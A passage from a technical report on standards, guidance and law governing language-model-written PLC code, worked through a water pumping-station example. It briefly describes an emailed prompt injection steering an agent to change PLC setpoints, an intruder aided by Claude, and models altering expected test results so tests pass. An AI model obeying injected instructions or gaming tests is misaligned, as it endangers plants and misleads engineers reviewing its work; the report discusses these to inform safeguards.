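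| D | Separated so that it has no effect on the safety function | A model reads copies of old pump records |

The scheme also has three technology classes. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs extra methods of design and checking, which engineers can identify. For class III, ISO and IEC knew of no suitable methods when they published the report in January 2024.

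It is unclear how these classes apply to model-written code. Structured Text is conventional software, so the cutoff program appears to be class I whoever wrote it. The model that wrote it is harder to classify. In ISO/IEC's example of a neural network, the underlying C++ libraries belong in class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be class II or III. The existing rules cover the finished code if an assessor classifies nothing else, but the engineer may need methods that don't exist yet if the assessor also classifies the model as a development tool.

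TR 5469 couldn't settle this because it contains no requirements. The certifier exida (2025) expected the next version of IEC 61508 to turn the contents of TR 5469 into requirements, but IEC has mostly left that to a separate document.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

Voting on the final texts of Parts 1, 2 and 3 of the new edition of IEC 61508 closed in November. IEC's 2026 catalogue entry for Part 1 still lists it as under development, and the 2010 edition remains the published one. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

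The 2025 drafts limited the rules on AI to a few inconsistent lines about scope. The draft of Part 1 covered class I software, and class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. It didn't extend the standard to class III software, though under a note, people could apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs it. The draft of Part 3, on software, listed classes I, II and III without making TS 22440 a condition for any of them. It mentioned TR 5469 and TS 22440 only in notes that BSI reproduces.

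IEC says in its public summary of the final Part 1 that the scope now clarifies AI by software technology class, with further references to outside guidance. The summary doesn't repeat the draft's condition for class II, so the published standard may not use the same wording.

The new rules on tools may matter more for model-written code than the lines on AI. IEC's 2026 summary of Part 3 lists new requirements for offline support tools in Annex H, which was already in the 2025 draft. In an earlier version of the scheme, which EL-Sayed presented in November 2024, a tool that generates code needs a confidence grade from 1 to 4, based on its impact on functional safety and on where its errors would be found.

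| Safety impact | Errors found in the tool's own input or output | Errors found in data derived from them | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No minimum | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | No minimum | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At grade 1, IEC would highly recommend a plan for using the tool and documentation for its users. At grade 3, it would add the tool's specification and evidence that its developers had verified it, and at grade 4, the tool's architecture and tests of its modules. Few users of a language model could get the evidence for grade 3, and it's hard to see what module tests would mean for a neural network.

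This scheme would largely remove the conflict between the two readings. The model would still be a tool, but thorough checks of its output would leave the engineer less to prove about the model itself. At a safety impact of 3, for example, a plant that caught the errors directly in the model's code would need grade 1 instead of grade 3. The final annex may have different grades.

The outcome could also depend on what counts as a check. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4 defines direct verification as a check of a tool's output that doesn't depend on any other software tool. That definition would cover an engineer reading the code but not a model checker. For model-written interlocks, a model checker is often better than an engineer at finding faults in code that looks reasonable line by line, so an assessor who gave more credit to direct verification would favour the weaker check.

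### Where TS 22440 stands

TS 22440 has three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 is guidance and Part 3 gives examples. The scope of Parts 1 and 2 includes AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety functions, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* confirms this for Part 2. TR 5469 mentioned only design and development, so the new document could cover a model that writes tests or formal properties as well as one that writes code.

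None of this is in force. IEC closed the comment period on Part 3 in April 2026. In June, the safety consultancy Reynolds & Moore, in *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026), still described the series as a draft whose content might change. Its examples were robots that make decisions, object recognition, machine fault prediction, and safety monitoring. All of these use AI in running systems, so the finished document may offer less help with code-writing models than its scope suggests.

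If IEC publishes the third edition first and keeps the draft's condition for class II, the standard will depend on a specification that engineers can't yet buy.

### Process plants and restricted languages

Chemical plants, refineries and similar sites use IEC 61511, which applies the principles of IEC 61508 to the process industries. It uses the same SIL scale and is written mainly for companies that use ready-made controllers to design and operate safety instrumented systems. Ed Marszal, who runs a process safety consultancy, remarks in the *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast* that defining a safety instrumented function takes surprisingly many definitions.

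IEC 61511 distinguishes programming languages by how much freedom they give the user. With a fixed program language, the user can only set parameters, such as the range of a pressure sensor. A limited variability language lets the user combine ready-made functions, as in a ladder diagram or function block diagram. A full variability language, such as C, lets a programmer write almost anything. IEC 61511 covers application programs written in the first two kinds of language, and engineers who use a full variability language must follow the software part of IEC 61508 instead.

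These restrictions reduce the kinds of errors a model can make. For example, a model that can only connect approved blocks can't write an endless loop, but it can still connect the wrong probe or set the timer to 60 seconds instead of two.

They also conflict with the models' strength in the TU Dresden comparison, where models did better with Structured Text than with diagrams. Structured Text is harder to classify than a diagram because it allows loops and free-form calculations, and safety controllers often accept only graphical programs. Good benchmark scores in Structured Text are therefore weak evidence of how well models would write the programs that a process plant's safety system is likely to need.

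### Control code with no safety function

Much of the work that vendors advertise for their models falls outside these rules. The pumping station's ordinary level control is there to keep water available, not to protect anyone, so it has no SIL and its programmer needs no tool evidence under IEC 61508. The 2025 draft of Part 1 also excludes a system that can meet the tolerable risk by itself and needs less reliability than SIL 1. Other duties, such as those in machinery law, may still apply.

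Even if engineers label a program as ordinary, the hazard analysis has to consider what happens when it fails, because that determines how often the safety system must act. As an example of usage level C, ISO/IEC describes AI outside the safety system that can raise or lower the demand on it.

Suppose a model writes no safety code but sets `StopLevel` in the ordinary controller to 4.0 metres for the 3.6-metre tank. If the station fills the tank twice a day, the water would reach the safety cutoff 730 times a year instead of once in ten years. If the cutoff still failed on one demand in 500, the tank would overflow about every eight months instead of once in 5,000 years, the rate the owner had accepted. The cutoff would also no longer qualify for the low-demand column of the SIL table, so the engineers would have to assess it again.

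## Security standards, official guidance and law

Security standards cover who can change a control system, what they can change and what record the change leaves, whereas IEC 61508 covers whether a safety function works when something goes wrong. The main security standard for industrial plants is IEC 62443, a series that the International Society of Automation (ISA) and IEC develop together. Its technical requirements date from 2013 and 2019, before models could write useful PLC code, but many apply to any "software process" and therefore to an agent. At the lowest security level, though, the rules on identity and authorisation cover only people.

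In December 2025, nine government agencies published non-binding advice on AI in operational technology. Some EU and US laws require manufacturers or operators to control and record software changes, whether a person or a model wrote them.

### Who is responsible for the model

ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from an alliance that ISA set up, describes four roles in IEC 62443.

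| Role | At the pumping station | Main duties | Main parts of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset owner | The water company | Runs the security programme, assesses risks, sets requirements | 2-1, 3-2 |
| Integration service provider | The engineering firm that built the station | Designs, configures, tests and hands over the system | 2-4, 3-2, 3-3 |
| Maintenance service provider | A contractor that looks after it | Supports the running system and installs patches | 2-3, 2-4 |
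| Product supplier | The maker of the PLC and its software | Develops products securely and supports them | 4-1, 4-2, 3-3 |

The developer of a language model has no role of its own. Siemens is the product supplier for Eigen, and the model behind Eigen is a component of that product. With CODESYS, the engineering firm or the water company chooses the model and has to assess it. The owner is accountable either way, and ISAGCA tells owners to set security requirements for their whole supply chain. For a hosted model, these could include a contract clause requiring the vendor to give notice before switching to a new version.

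### Zones, conduits and security levels

Under Part 3-2, the owner divides the system into zones to limit how far an intruder can get. Each zone is a group of equipment with similar risks and security needs, and the communication channels between zones are called conduits. At the pumping station, the PLC and the operator's screen could form one zone and the separate safety cutoff another. Part 3-2 also calls for separating business computers, wireless devices, devices on external networks and devices that connect only temporarily, such as an engineer's laptop.

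An agent can connect zones that a firewall keeps apart. Suppose an agent on an engineer's laptop can read email and change setpoints. An attacker could put instructions in an email, and the agent might carry them out on the PLC. The owner would have to treat the agent as part of a conduit between the office and the control system, and decide what may pass through it.

The owner then sets a security level for each zone, based on the attacker it should withstand.

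| Security level | Protects against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental violation |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to control systems |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extended resources and high motivation |

That is the target level. A product also has a capability level, which it can reach if someone configures it properly, and the running system has an achieved level. If the station's target is 2 and the PLC is capable of 2, but nobody has changed the PLC's default password, the achieved level will probably be lower.

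Language models make the distinction between levels 2 and 3 less clear. The Monterrey intruder's own skills fit level 2, but Claude recognised the server that led to the control systems. Plant operators who chose level 2 because few attackers understand PLCs may need to reconsider.

The IEC 62443 security levels are a poor fit for a model's own mistakes, because each level above 1 assumes a more capable attacker. An agent that overwrites the wrong setpoint is closest to the "coincidental violation" of level 1. The standard does take accidents into account. ISAGCA lists insiders who cause harm by accident among the threats, and Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, quotes a draft definition of security that includes freedom from accidental change. But a plant that moves from level 2 to level 3 mainly gains protection against skilled attackers,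 and its model-written code may be no more reliable than before.

### Rules for people and rules for software

The table shows how the requirements apply to an agent. The levels are those of Part 3-3, which covers whole control systems.

| Requirement | Applies from | Does it cover an agent? | Where it assumes a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Level 1 for people, level 2 for software | Yes, from level 2 | Level 1 |
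| Authorisation | Level 1 for people, level 2 for all users | Yes, from level 2 | Level 1; assigning permissions to roles; supervisor override |
| Dual approval | Level 4 | Unclear | Doesn't specify whether software may approve |
| Audit records | Level 1 | Yes, the source can be software | Proof of who acted, below level 4 |
| Software integrity | Level 1 | Yes, for unauthorised changes | Relies on whoever authorises a change |
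| Secure development (Part 4-1) | No security level | Only if the agent is a product or helps to build one | Doesn't cover a program written for one plant |

IEC (2013) has one requirement for identifying human users and another for identifying software processes and devices. *Appendix 5 Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard*, a book's table of the requirements, shows that the second applies from security level 2 and that each process needs a unique identity from level 3. An agent with its own login meets the definition of a software process. But if the water company's MCP server connects to the PLC with an operator's password, the PLC will treat the agent as that operator. This can happen even if the system has every capability that level 3 requires, because the plant still has to use those capabilities.

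**Authorisation.** The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source project for industrial versions of Linux, has published notes on an assessment of its software against Part 4-2, which covers components. The notes list authorisation "for all users (humans, software processes and devices)" as an addition to the basic requirement. A plant can use this authorisation to let an agent read the water level but not change `StopLevel`.

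Permissions usually cover an action but not the value it sets, so an agent allowed to change `StopLevel` could set it above the top of the tank. A separate requirement on input validation is more useful because it calls for checks on the content of inputs that affect the process, for example that `StopLevel` is within its 3.2-metre limit.

**Dual approval** requires two approvals before an action that could seriously affect the process. It would suit a new program for the cutoff or a large change of setpoint. The requirement applies only at level 4, so few plants will have dual approval because of it alone. CIP marks it "not applicable" in its notes, so a plant can't assume that every component assessed against Part 4-2 provides it.

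IEC doesn't specify whether an agent could be one of the two approvers. A plant should probably require two people, or at least not accept two copies of one model, which could make the same misreading. It also can't require dual approval everywhere. ISAGCA notes that access control must not prevent essential functions, which include safety functions and the operator's ability to see and control the equipment. An emergency stop therefore shouldn't have to wait for a second approval.

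**Audit records** must cover configuration changes, among other events. Each record gives the time, the source (a device, software process or user account), the type of event and the result. A record could show that an agent changed `StopLevel` at 02:14, but it wouldn't have to show which model the agent was running, what someone had asked it to do or why it chose the new value.

A related requirement, non-repudiation, is the ability to prove who took an action. Part 3-3 applies it to human users at level 3 and extends it to software and devices only at level 4. A system could therefore meet the level 3 requirement by proving that an engineer didn't make a change, even if it couldn't prove that the agent did.

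**Software integrity** concerns unauthorised changes. It would help against an agent, or an attacker like those in advisory AA26-231A, altering the PLC program without permission. It wouldn't stop the version of the pumping station program with the misplaced cutoff if an engineer had approved it, because that change would be authorised.

Another requirement, "Deterministic output", is that the controller's outputs must go to a predetermined state if an attack makes normal operation impossible. At the pumping station, that state would probably be both pumps off. The requirement does not concern variation in a language model's answers.

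**Secure development** applies to the product supplier. Part 4-1 requires suppliers to model threats by tracing data flows, trust boundaries and possible routes of attack, and to deal with any problems they find before they release the product. If Siemens followed Part 4-1 for Eigen, it would have to consider what happens when an uploaded document contains hidden instructions. If Siemens used a model to write a PLC's internal software, that code would have to go through the same process.

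The engineering firm writes the pumping station's program for one site, so the program isn't a product in this sense. The relevant parts are 2-4, on service providers, and 2-1, on the owner's security programme. A supplier's certificate for Part 4-1 therefore doesn't show that anyone checked the code its AI assistant wrote for a customer.

### What ISA and IEC have said about AI

ISA set out its official position in *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation* (November 2025). The paper describes the technology as immature, with "no well-established assurance regime and a lack of clear standards". It says AI must not make unsafe decisions that could affect people, and warns about attacks such as hidden instructions and about systems with too much freedom to act. It recommends starting with ISA's existing standards, including IEC 62443, but doesn't explain how to apply them to an agent or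 to code that a model wrote.

ISA (2025) forbids entering its standards into any AI tool and says it will suspend the access of licensees who do so. Engineers who want to ask a chatbot whether a design complies with IEC 62443 are therefore not allowed to give it ISA's text of the standard. However, ISA's position paper lists compliance assessment among the benefits of generative AI.

IEC doesn't appear to have issued a comparable position. Rudy Belliardi is secretary of TC 65, the IEC committee responsible for industrial automation, but he presented his slides at a NIST workshop in May 2026 as his own opinions. In his view, AI in manufacturing still has to meet the current security and safety standards. He also lists ways in which agents strain them:

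- IEC 62443 assigns duties to fixed roles, but an agent can change roles.
- An investigator may be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same input can lead to a different output.
- Developers may have to retrain a model where they would have patched a single component.
- Auditing an agent's decisions may not be possible.

Belliardi considers security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing more urgent than functional safety standards, and further behind. They lack, among other things, tests, rules for human involvement, and support for logs that record an agent's reasons. TC 65 has set up a group on industrial agents, which plans to start a new series, IEC 63718, with five parts. In May, only the first part, on fundamentals, was past the preparation stage. New editions of Parts 2-1, 2-4 and 3-3 of IEC 62443 were also in progress, so IEC could still cover agents in their requirements.

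### The guidance of December 2025

The most specific official advice comes from nine agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They published it on 3 December 2025, led by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate. The advice covers language models and agents as well as older kinds of machine learning.

The guidance says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because it may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. This clearly applies to a model that decides whether to trip the pumps while a tank is filling. It is less clear whether it applies to a model that writes the cutoff program, since the finished program runs without the model. But the model may have set a value in that program, such as a two-second delay,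 and setting that value is also a safety decision. A cautious plant would have an engineer set such values before asking for any code.

**Intervention points.** If an AI system only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting these through the plant's existing change management process. If it actively updates control logic, they advise using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state as triggers for involving a person. The pumping station could require an operator to approve any `StopLevel` above 3.0 metres, and any change made while a second level gauge disagrees with the first or while the station is starting up.

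This is sensible, but the agencies set no limit on how many decisions one person should review, which was the difficulty with Rosenthal's column. They do warn that when AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to log the AI under an identity distinct from those of machines and users. This is stricter than IEC 62443, under which an agent could look like any other software process. A separate identity would help staff tell the agent's automated writes from an attacker's. The log would not show that code came from a chatbot if an engineer copied it and downloaded it to the controller personally.

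**Data pushed out of the OT network.** The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no lasting access to the OT network. They recommend one-way transfer for data sent to business systems. An agent on the office network could then study the pumping station's records and suggest a lower `StopLevel` for the night, but a person would have to enter it. An MCP server that can write to the PLC needs a path into the OT network. The agencies express only a preference, so they do not rule out such a server, but a plant that installs one gives up much of this protection.

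**Fallback.** Plants should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation, and should decide beforehand how poorly the AI must perform before they switch. Their emergency and safety procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment without it. A manual fallback is of little use at the pumping station if nobody on shift has operated the pumps by hand for years.

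The guidance also advises owners who are buying AI to ask vendors where a model runs, whether the product works without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can turn its AI features off. It says vendors should tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. The agencies class logic diagrams and other engineering data as highly valuable to attackers, and advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by an outside party. This advice is hard to reconcile with using Eigen, which reads whole projects in the cloud.

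The agencies admit that current international AI standards are mostly written for office IT. The three standards they recommend, all from the European standards institute ETSI, cover AI security in general. Their detailed example is also an easy case, a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance and can only read OT data. They expect language models mainly on business networks, at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model. Beckhoff's planned assistant for running machines would be much closer to the equipment, and a plant that used it would have to work out many of the details itself.

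### Contracts

IEC states that its publications are recommendations, so a plant doesn't have to follow IEC 62443 unless a law or contract requires it. Contracts often matter more in practice. According to a presentation from about 2023 by ISASecure, which runs ISA's certification schemes, major oil and gas companies were requiring products with at least security level 2, where the identity and authorisation requirements begin to cover software. A level 1 controller may be able to restrict people but not software agents.

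Owners can also have a whole site certified. ISASecure's *Automation and Control System Security Assurance (ACSSA) Certification* (2026) covers the installed control system and the owner's procedures. The owner must be fully accountable for managing, operating and maintaining all the hardware and software in the system. A model that runs on a vendor's servers may therefore have to be excluded from the certified system, even if engineers use it every day.

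### Binding law

The table separates legal duties from contractual requirements and advice.

| Text | Status | Who has to act | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Mandatory | Makers of machines, and anyone who substantially modifies one | From 20 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mandatory | Mainly makers of digital products | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
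| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Mandatory | Providers and users of AI safety components | From 2 December 2027 |
| CIP-010, US power grid | Mandatory | Operators of higher-impact grid systems | Already applies |
| IEC 62443 | Contractual where a buyer requires it | Suppliers, integrators and owners | Set by the contract |
| December 2025 guidance | Advice | Nobody | Published 3 December 2025 |

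The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) comes closest to regulating changes to a PLC program. A machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration. It must also be able to keep a log of each version of the safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after the upload. If pumps were sold as a packaged machine with a safety cutoff, the log would record when someone replaced the cutoff program, but it wouldn't have to record that a language model wrote the new one.

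The regulation can also transfer the manufacturer's duties to a machine's owner. This happens when the owner changes the machine, physically or digitally, in a way its maker hadn't planned, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective devices. An owner who used a model to rewrite a machine's control program could therefore become responsible for showing that the machine is safe.

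The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

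A model that decided when to shut off a water company's pumps would probably count as high-risk, but a chatbot that drafted the shutoff program probably wouldn't, because the program contains no AI when it runs. The legal duties would then depend on whether the model runs during operation, even though a mistake in either case could cause the same flooding.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers controllers and engineering software. Manufacturers must protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and their products must be able to record relevant activity. Manufacturers already have to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. The act also covers a manufacturer's own cloud service if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. That could include a vendor's built-in assistant, but probably not a model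 that the customer chose and connected through MCP.

European standards bodies are amending two product parts of IEC 62443. The entry for CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026), on secure development, gives a publication date of August 2027. *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), listed by the Greek standards body ELOT, shows planned changes to the component requirements, including those on identity. If the EU recognises the amended parts under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers could use them to show compliance. They would have less than four months after publication to adapt before most of the act's duties begin.

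In the United States, the clearest rule on configuration changes is CIP-010, a critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the corporation's standards and can enforce them. For systems with a medium or high impact on the grid, operators must keep a baseline record of the firmware or operating system, installed software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. They must authorise and document any change from that baseline, check its effect on security controls and update the baseline within 30 days. For high-impact systems, they must also test the change before making it, where technically feasible.

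A model-written program should go through these steps if the operator counts PLC code as custom software. But the tests focus on whether the change weakens security, so a program with the wrong cutoff could pass them. CIP-010 also requires operators to verify the source of some software before installing it, but not of custom software. Setpoints aren't among the baseline items, so a model that only adjusted setpoints wouldn't trigger the rule.

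## Whether existing change control can absorb model-written code

Industrial plants already alter control programs through a procedure called change control, or management of change, in which someone requests a change and people then assess, test, approve, install and record it. The rules apply whoever wrote the code, so a plant can put a model's program through the same steps as an engineer's. Review capacity is the harder problem, because a model can write changes faster than people can check them, and survey evidence suggests that many companies spend only a few hours a month reviewing PLC code.

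### A rule that makes the pumps take turns

In the pumping station program, pump 1 always starts first, so it will wear out sooner than pump 2. Suppose the water company wants the pumps to take turns. An engineer could replace the two starting lines with these:

```
IF Level < 2.0 AND NOT Pump1 AND NOT Pump2 THEN
    Pump1 := NOT Pump1Last;
    Pump2 := Pump1Last;
    Pump1Last := Pump1;
END_IF;
IF Level < 1.5 THEN Pump1 := TRUE; Pump2 := TRUE; END_IF;
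```

`Pump1Last` stores whether pump 1 started the previous filling. When the level falls below 2.0 metres and both pumps are off, the pump that didn't start the previous filling starts. Below 1.5 metres both run, as before. The lines that stop the pumps don't change and stay at the end.

Wrong versions can look very similar to the correct one and still compile. If a model leaves out the condition that both pumps are off, the program swaps the pumps on every scan while the level is between 1.5 and 2.0 metres. If the program instead swaps them each time the level drops below 2.0 metres, ripples can cause a second drop a moment later, which starts the second pump while the first is still running.

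### Request and impact assessment

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, requires employers to have written procedures for assessing a change before they make it. These must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time it needs and who must authorise it. The rule applies to sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It exempts remote facilities that staff visit only periodically, so many pumping stations fall outside it, but a water company could still follow the same steps.

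Program changes belong in this procedure. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes, along with changes to alarms and interlocks. OSHA's *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion* also names controls and computerised systems.

The rule has an exception for a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. When a model tidies up an old program in a rewrite intended to leave its behavior unchanged, nobody knows whether the new code still satisfies the specification until someone has reviewed and tested it. A plant that used the exception for such a rewrite would skip the checks that could justify using it.

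A request such as "make the pumps take turns" also leaves out facts that affect whether the code will work. Pump 2 might be too small to meet the morning demand by itself. Pump 1 might be away for repair, in which case the code above would try to start a missing pump at every second filling, and the water would fall to 1.5 metres before pump 2 came on. An engineer who works at the station would probably think of both problems, but a model has only the request and the project files.

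Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe this difficulty at Fraunhofer, a German applied research organisation. They gave a model the input and output list, signal names and existing programs of a small machine that sorts coloured metal discs. They still had to explain where the disc magazines were, which sensor signal meant that a magazine was loaded, and which way the conveyor moved. In their experience, agents often need information about the plant's real set-up to write correct code.

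The assessment also has to cover the rest of the program. According to *Towards establishing formal verification and inductive code synthesis in the PLC domain* (2021), older PLC code is often hard to understand, so changing it takes a lot of work and carries a high risk of errors. A model might help by finding other routines that assume pump 1 always leads, such as an alarm that treats pump 2 running alone as a fault.

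How thorough the assessment should be depends on the change. OSHA suggests that a checklist and one authorised person may be enough if the effect is "minor and well understood". For a complex or significant change, it suggests a formal hazard evaluation, with approval from operations, maintenance and safety staff. Even a change as short as the six-line alternation rule can need the formal evaluation if a model wrote it, because there may be no one who understands it the way an engineer would probably understand their own code.

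### Coding and review

An agent may change more than the request covers. If it reorganises the whole program while adding the alternation rule, the reviewer has to check the cutoff again as well as the new lines. A comparison tool shows which lines differ, but not how the new lines affect the old ones. The new code sets the same two variables that the cutoff clears, so its position in the program matters even if the cutoff's text is unchanged.

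When an engineer writes a program, a reviewer can ask them why a line is there. Someone who submits a program written by a model may not know. The reviewer then has to infer the line's purpose from the code, which is difficult when the code is wrong but looks reasonable.

There is little evidence on how many faults PLC reviewers catch. Yang and colleagues had five people rate programs, including three engineers with 8, 7 and 2.5 years of PLC experience. The engineer with seven years, who had strict standards, judged seven of ten samples satisfactory. These ratings are opinions about quality, and to measure a catch rate, researchers would have to put known faults into programs and count how many the reviewers found. Each sample also paired a requirement with its own piece of code, whereas someone reviewing the alternation rule has to consider the whole station.

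### Tests and approval

In NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) tell industrial plants to document, test and approve a change before deploying it.

For the alternation rule, an engineer could connect the program to a simulated tank and try an ordinary filling, a rippling surface, a missing pump and a restart in the middle of a filling. The engineer should also repeat the test with a stuck level sensor and a wet probe, even though it doesn't involve alternation, because a model could have put the new lines after the cutoff. Each test has to check the outputs on every scan, because the version that swaps the pumps continually would pass a check made only after the tank was full, when both pumps are off.

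A model can write these tests quickly, so the time they take to write is no longer a reason to skip them. Someone still has to decide what the station should do in each case. Whoever approves the change should also check whether the model altered the expected results, since CODESYS warns that models sometimes do this to make a test pass.

OSHA also requires employers to inform and train affected staff before the changed process starts. At the pumping station, operators would need to know that pump 2 starting first is now normal. For computerised controls, OSHA advises that the operating instructions describe the software's logic, which may not be apparent to the operator. A model could draft that description, but if it misread the request, it might describe the rule it was supposed to write instead of the one in the program.

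Under NIST's *CM-3*, a general rule for US government computer systems, an organisation reviews each proposed change and approves or rejects it after considering its effects on security and privacy. If a model was involved, the approver should also ask where the project files were sent. Stouffer and colleagues include PLC code among the sensitive data a plant should protect, and suggest a risk analysis before storing such data in the cloud.

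For safety systems, a 2004 US standard quoted in the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* requires procedures to initiate, document, review, implement and approve every change except a like-for-like replacement. If the pumps' cutoff were part of a safety system, the plant would probably also have to justify using the model as a development tool.

### Backup, download and the first fillings

Stouffer and colleagues' advice on backups applies whether a person or a model wrote the program. They advise plants to make backups part of change control, test that they can restore them, and keep a copy of the PLC logic far enough from the original that the same storm or fire can't destroy both.

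The backup needs to include the program running in the controller as well as the project file in the office. Suppose a technician lengthened the probe's delay from two seconds to three last winter, directly in the running PLC, and didn't update the project file. A model that starts from the file will produce a program with the old delay, and downloading it will erase the technician's change. An engineer could make the same mistake, but someone who works at the station might remember the edit.

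Plants can install many changes only during scheduled maintenance, according to Stouffer and colleagues. Yet *Maturity variations of PLC-based control software* (Vogel-Heuser, Ocker and Neumann, 2018) describes online changes to running production systems as mandatory. Both can be true, because a factory may have urgent changes that can't wait for the next shutdown. Reviewers have the least time to check these changes.

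After the download, the engineer should compare the program in the controller with the approved copy and then watch the pumps for more than one filling, because the first proves little. If the engineer used an online change while pump 1 was running, the new variable `Pump1Last` starts as FALSE, so pump 1 will lead the next filling as well, and pump 2 will first lead the one after that. Someone who left after one filling could think the rule had failed when it was working, or could miss a real failure.

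OSHA requires a safety review before start-up when a modification is significant enough to change the plant's safety information, which includes its interlocks. The alternation rule probably wouldn't need this review, but a new cutoff would.

### The record

According to OSHA, a typical change form has space for the purpose of the change, its technical basis, its safety effects, the approvals, and the duration of any temporary change. It has no space for the author of the code. A plant could easily add the model's name and version, the prompt, and the edits an engineer made afterwards. If the plant later found that one model often mishandled restarts, it could look up every other program that model had written.

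Some plants keep their records in logbooks, but Stouffer and colleagues suggest a central system so that staff can see whether each change had the proper tests and approvals. This advice matters more as the number of changes grows, because paper logbooks kept at separate stations are hard to search.

### Stepped access from chat to deployment

A coding assistant can enforce some of these steps itself. Kersting and Benndorf propose four levels of access:

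1. **Advice.** The model answers questions in text and can't use any tools.
2. **Code.** It writes a program when the engineer asks for one, and shows it in the chat.
3. **Compilation.** The engineer starts the compiler, and the assistant returns any errors.
4. **Deployment.** The engineer confirms the download to the PLC.

In the demonstration, an engineer asks for a sequence of five discs in particular colours, two of them with inserts. The model writes the code using the machine's own signal names, and the code compiles. The engineer then asks whether a black disc can also receive an insert, compiles the new version, downloads it and starts the machine. Each step with larger consequences happens only when the engineer asks for it. By contrast, CODESYS's description of its own loop doesn't make clear when the engineer has to approve a step.

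But none of the four levels covers testing or approval by a second person. In the example, a successful compilation leads straight to the download. This is reasonable for a demonstration machine, where a mistake puts a disc in the wrong box. At the pumping station, the same levels would let one engineer install the version that swaps the pumps on every scan. The water company could add a simulated test and a colleague's approval between compilation and deployment, and have the software refuse to download without them.

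The engineer in the example also chose to delete the controller's stored values during the download. At the pumping station, this would clear `Pump1Last`, so pump 1 would lead the next filling even if it had led the last one.

Kersting and Benndorf have demonstrated the system on one machine with one make of controller, but haven't yet measured how well it works. They plan to compare programs written with and without information about the plant. They also say that testing whether the code works would require real hardware or expert review, because code that compiles may still not work.

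### How companies handle PLC code today

All these steps depend on a plant following its procedure, and whether plants do so is less well documented than the rules are. The most detailed figures come from a survey of 200 US executives and managers in Copia Automation's *1st Annual State of Industrial DevOps Report* (2024). Copia sells version control for PLC code, so it has a commercial interest in the findings.

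Of the respondents, 99% had a process for reviewing PLC code, but 81% said their team spent four hours a month or less on review. Respondents reported an average of 45 hours a month on debugging, and 78% said ad hoc fixes were commonplace. About three quarters of the organisations had more than 500 PLCs, so four hours a month would be very little if one team looked after all of an organisation's PLCs.

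Some ad hoc fixes are recorded, but they often start as temporary measures. OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent, so it advises plants to set and monitor a time limit for them. Chatbots could make this problem worse because a technician who would once have waited for the programmer can now get a workaround in a minute, at any hour.

Record-keeping is also inconsistent. *The tipping point is here*, Copia Automation's report on its 2025 survey, found that 44% of teams used version control from office IT, 40% used manual spreadsheets and 27% saved files informally on personal drives. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some teams must use more than one method. When asked why they were investing, 53% wanted to improve basic PLC management and version control, and 51% wanted to integrate AI and automate code generation. Some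 companies may therefore start generating code before they have a reliable record of the code they already run.

These numbers need careful reading because the answers came from managers and executives, who may not know what happens on a night shift. Copia Automation's *Closing the perception gap* found that top executives often blamed stoppages on code and security breaches, while plant managers more often named hardware faults and human error. Top executives' estimate of the cost of an hour's stoppage was also 51% higher. The 2024 sample included car makers, electronics firms and retailers, whose habits may differ from those of a water company.

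The largest companies have many controllers to track. Automation Magazine's *New Copia Automation report reveals $4.29M/hour downtime cost for C-Suite* gives an average of more than 2,000 PLCs per enterprise in the 2025 survey. It also lists resistance to change as the main barrier to better code management, ahead of money, so buying a tool may not be enough.

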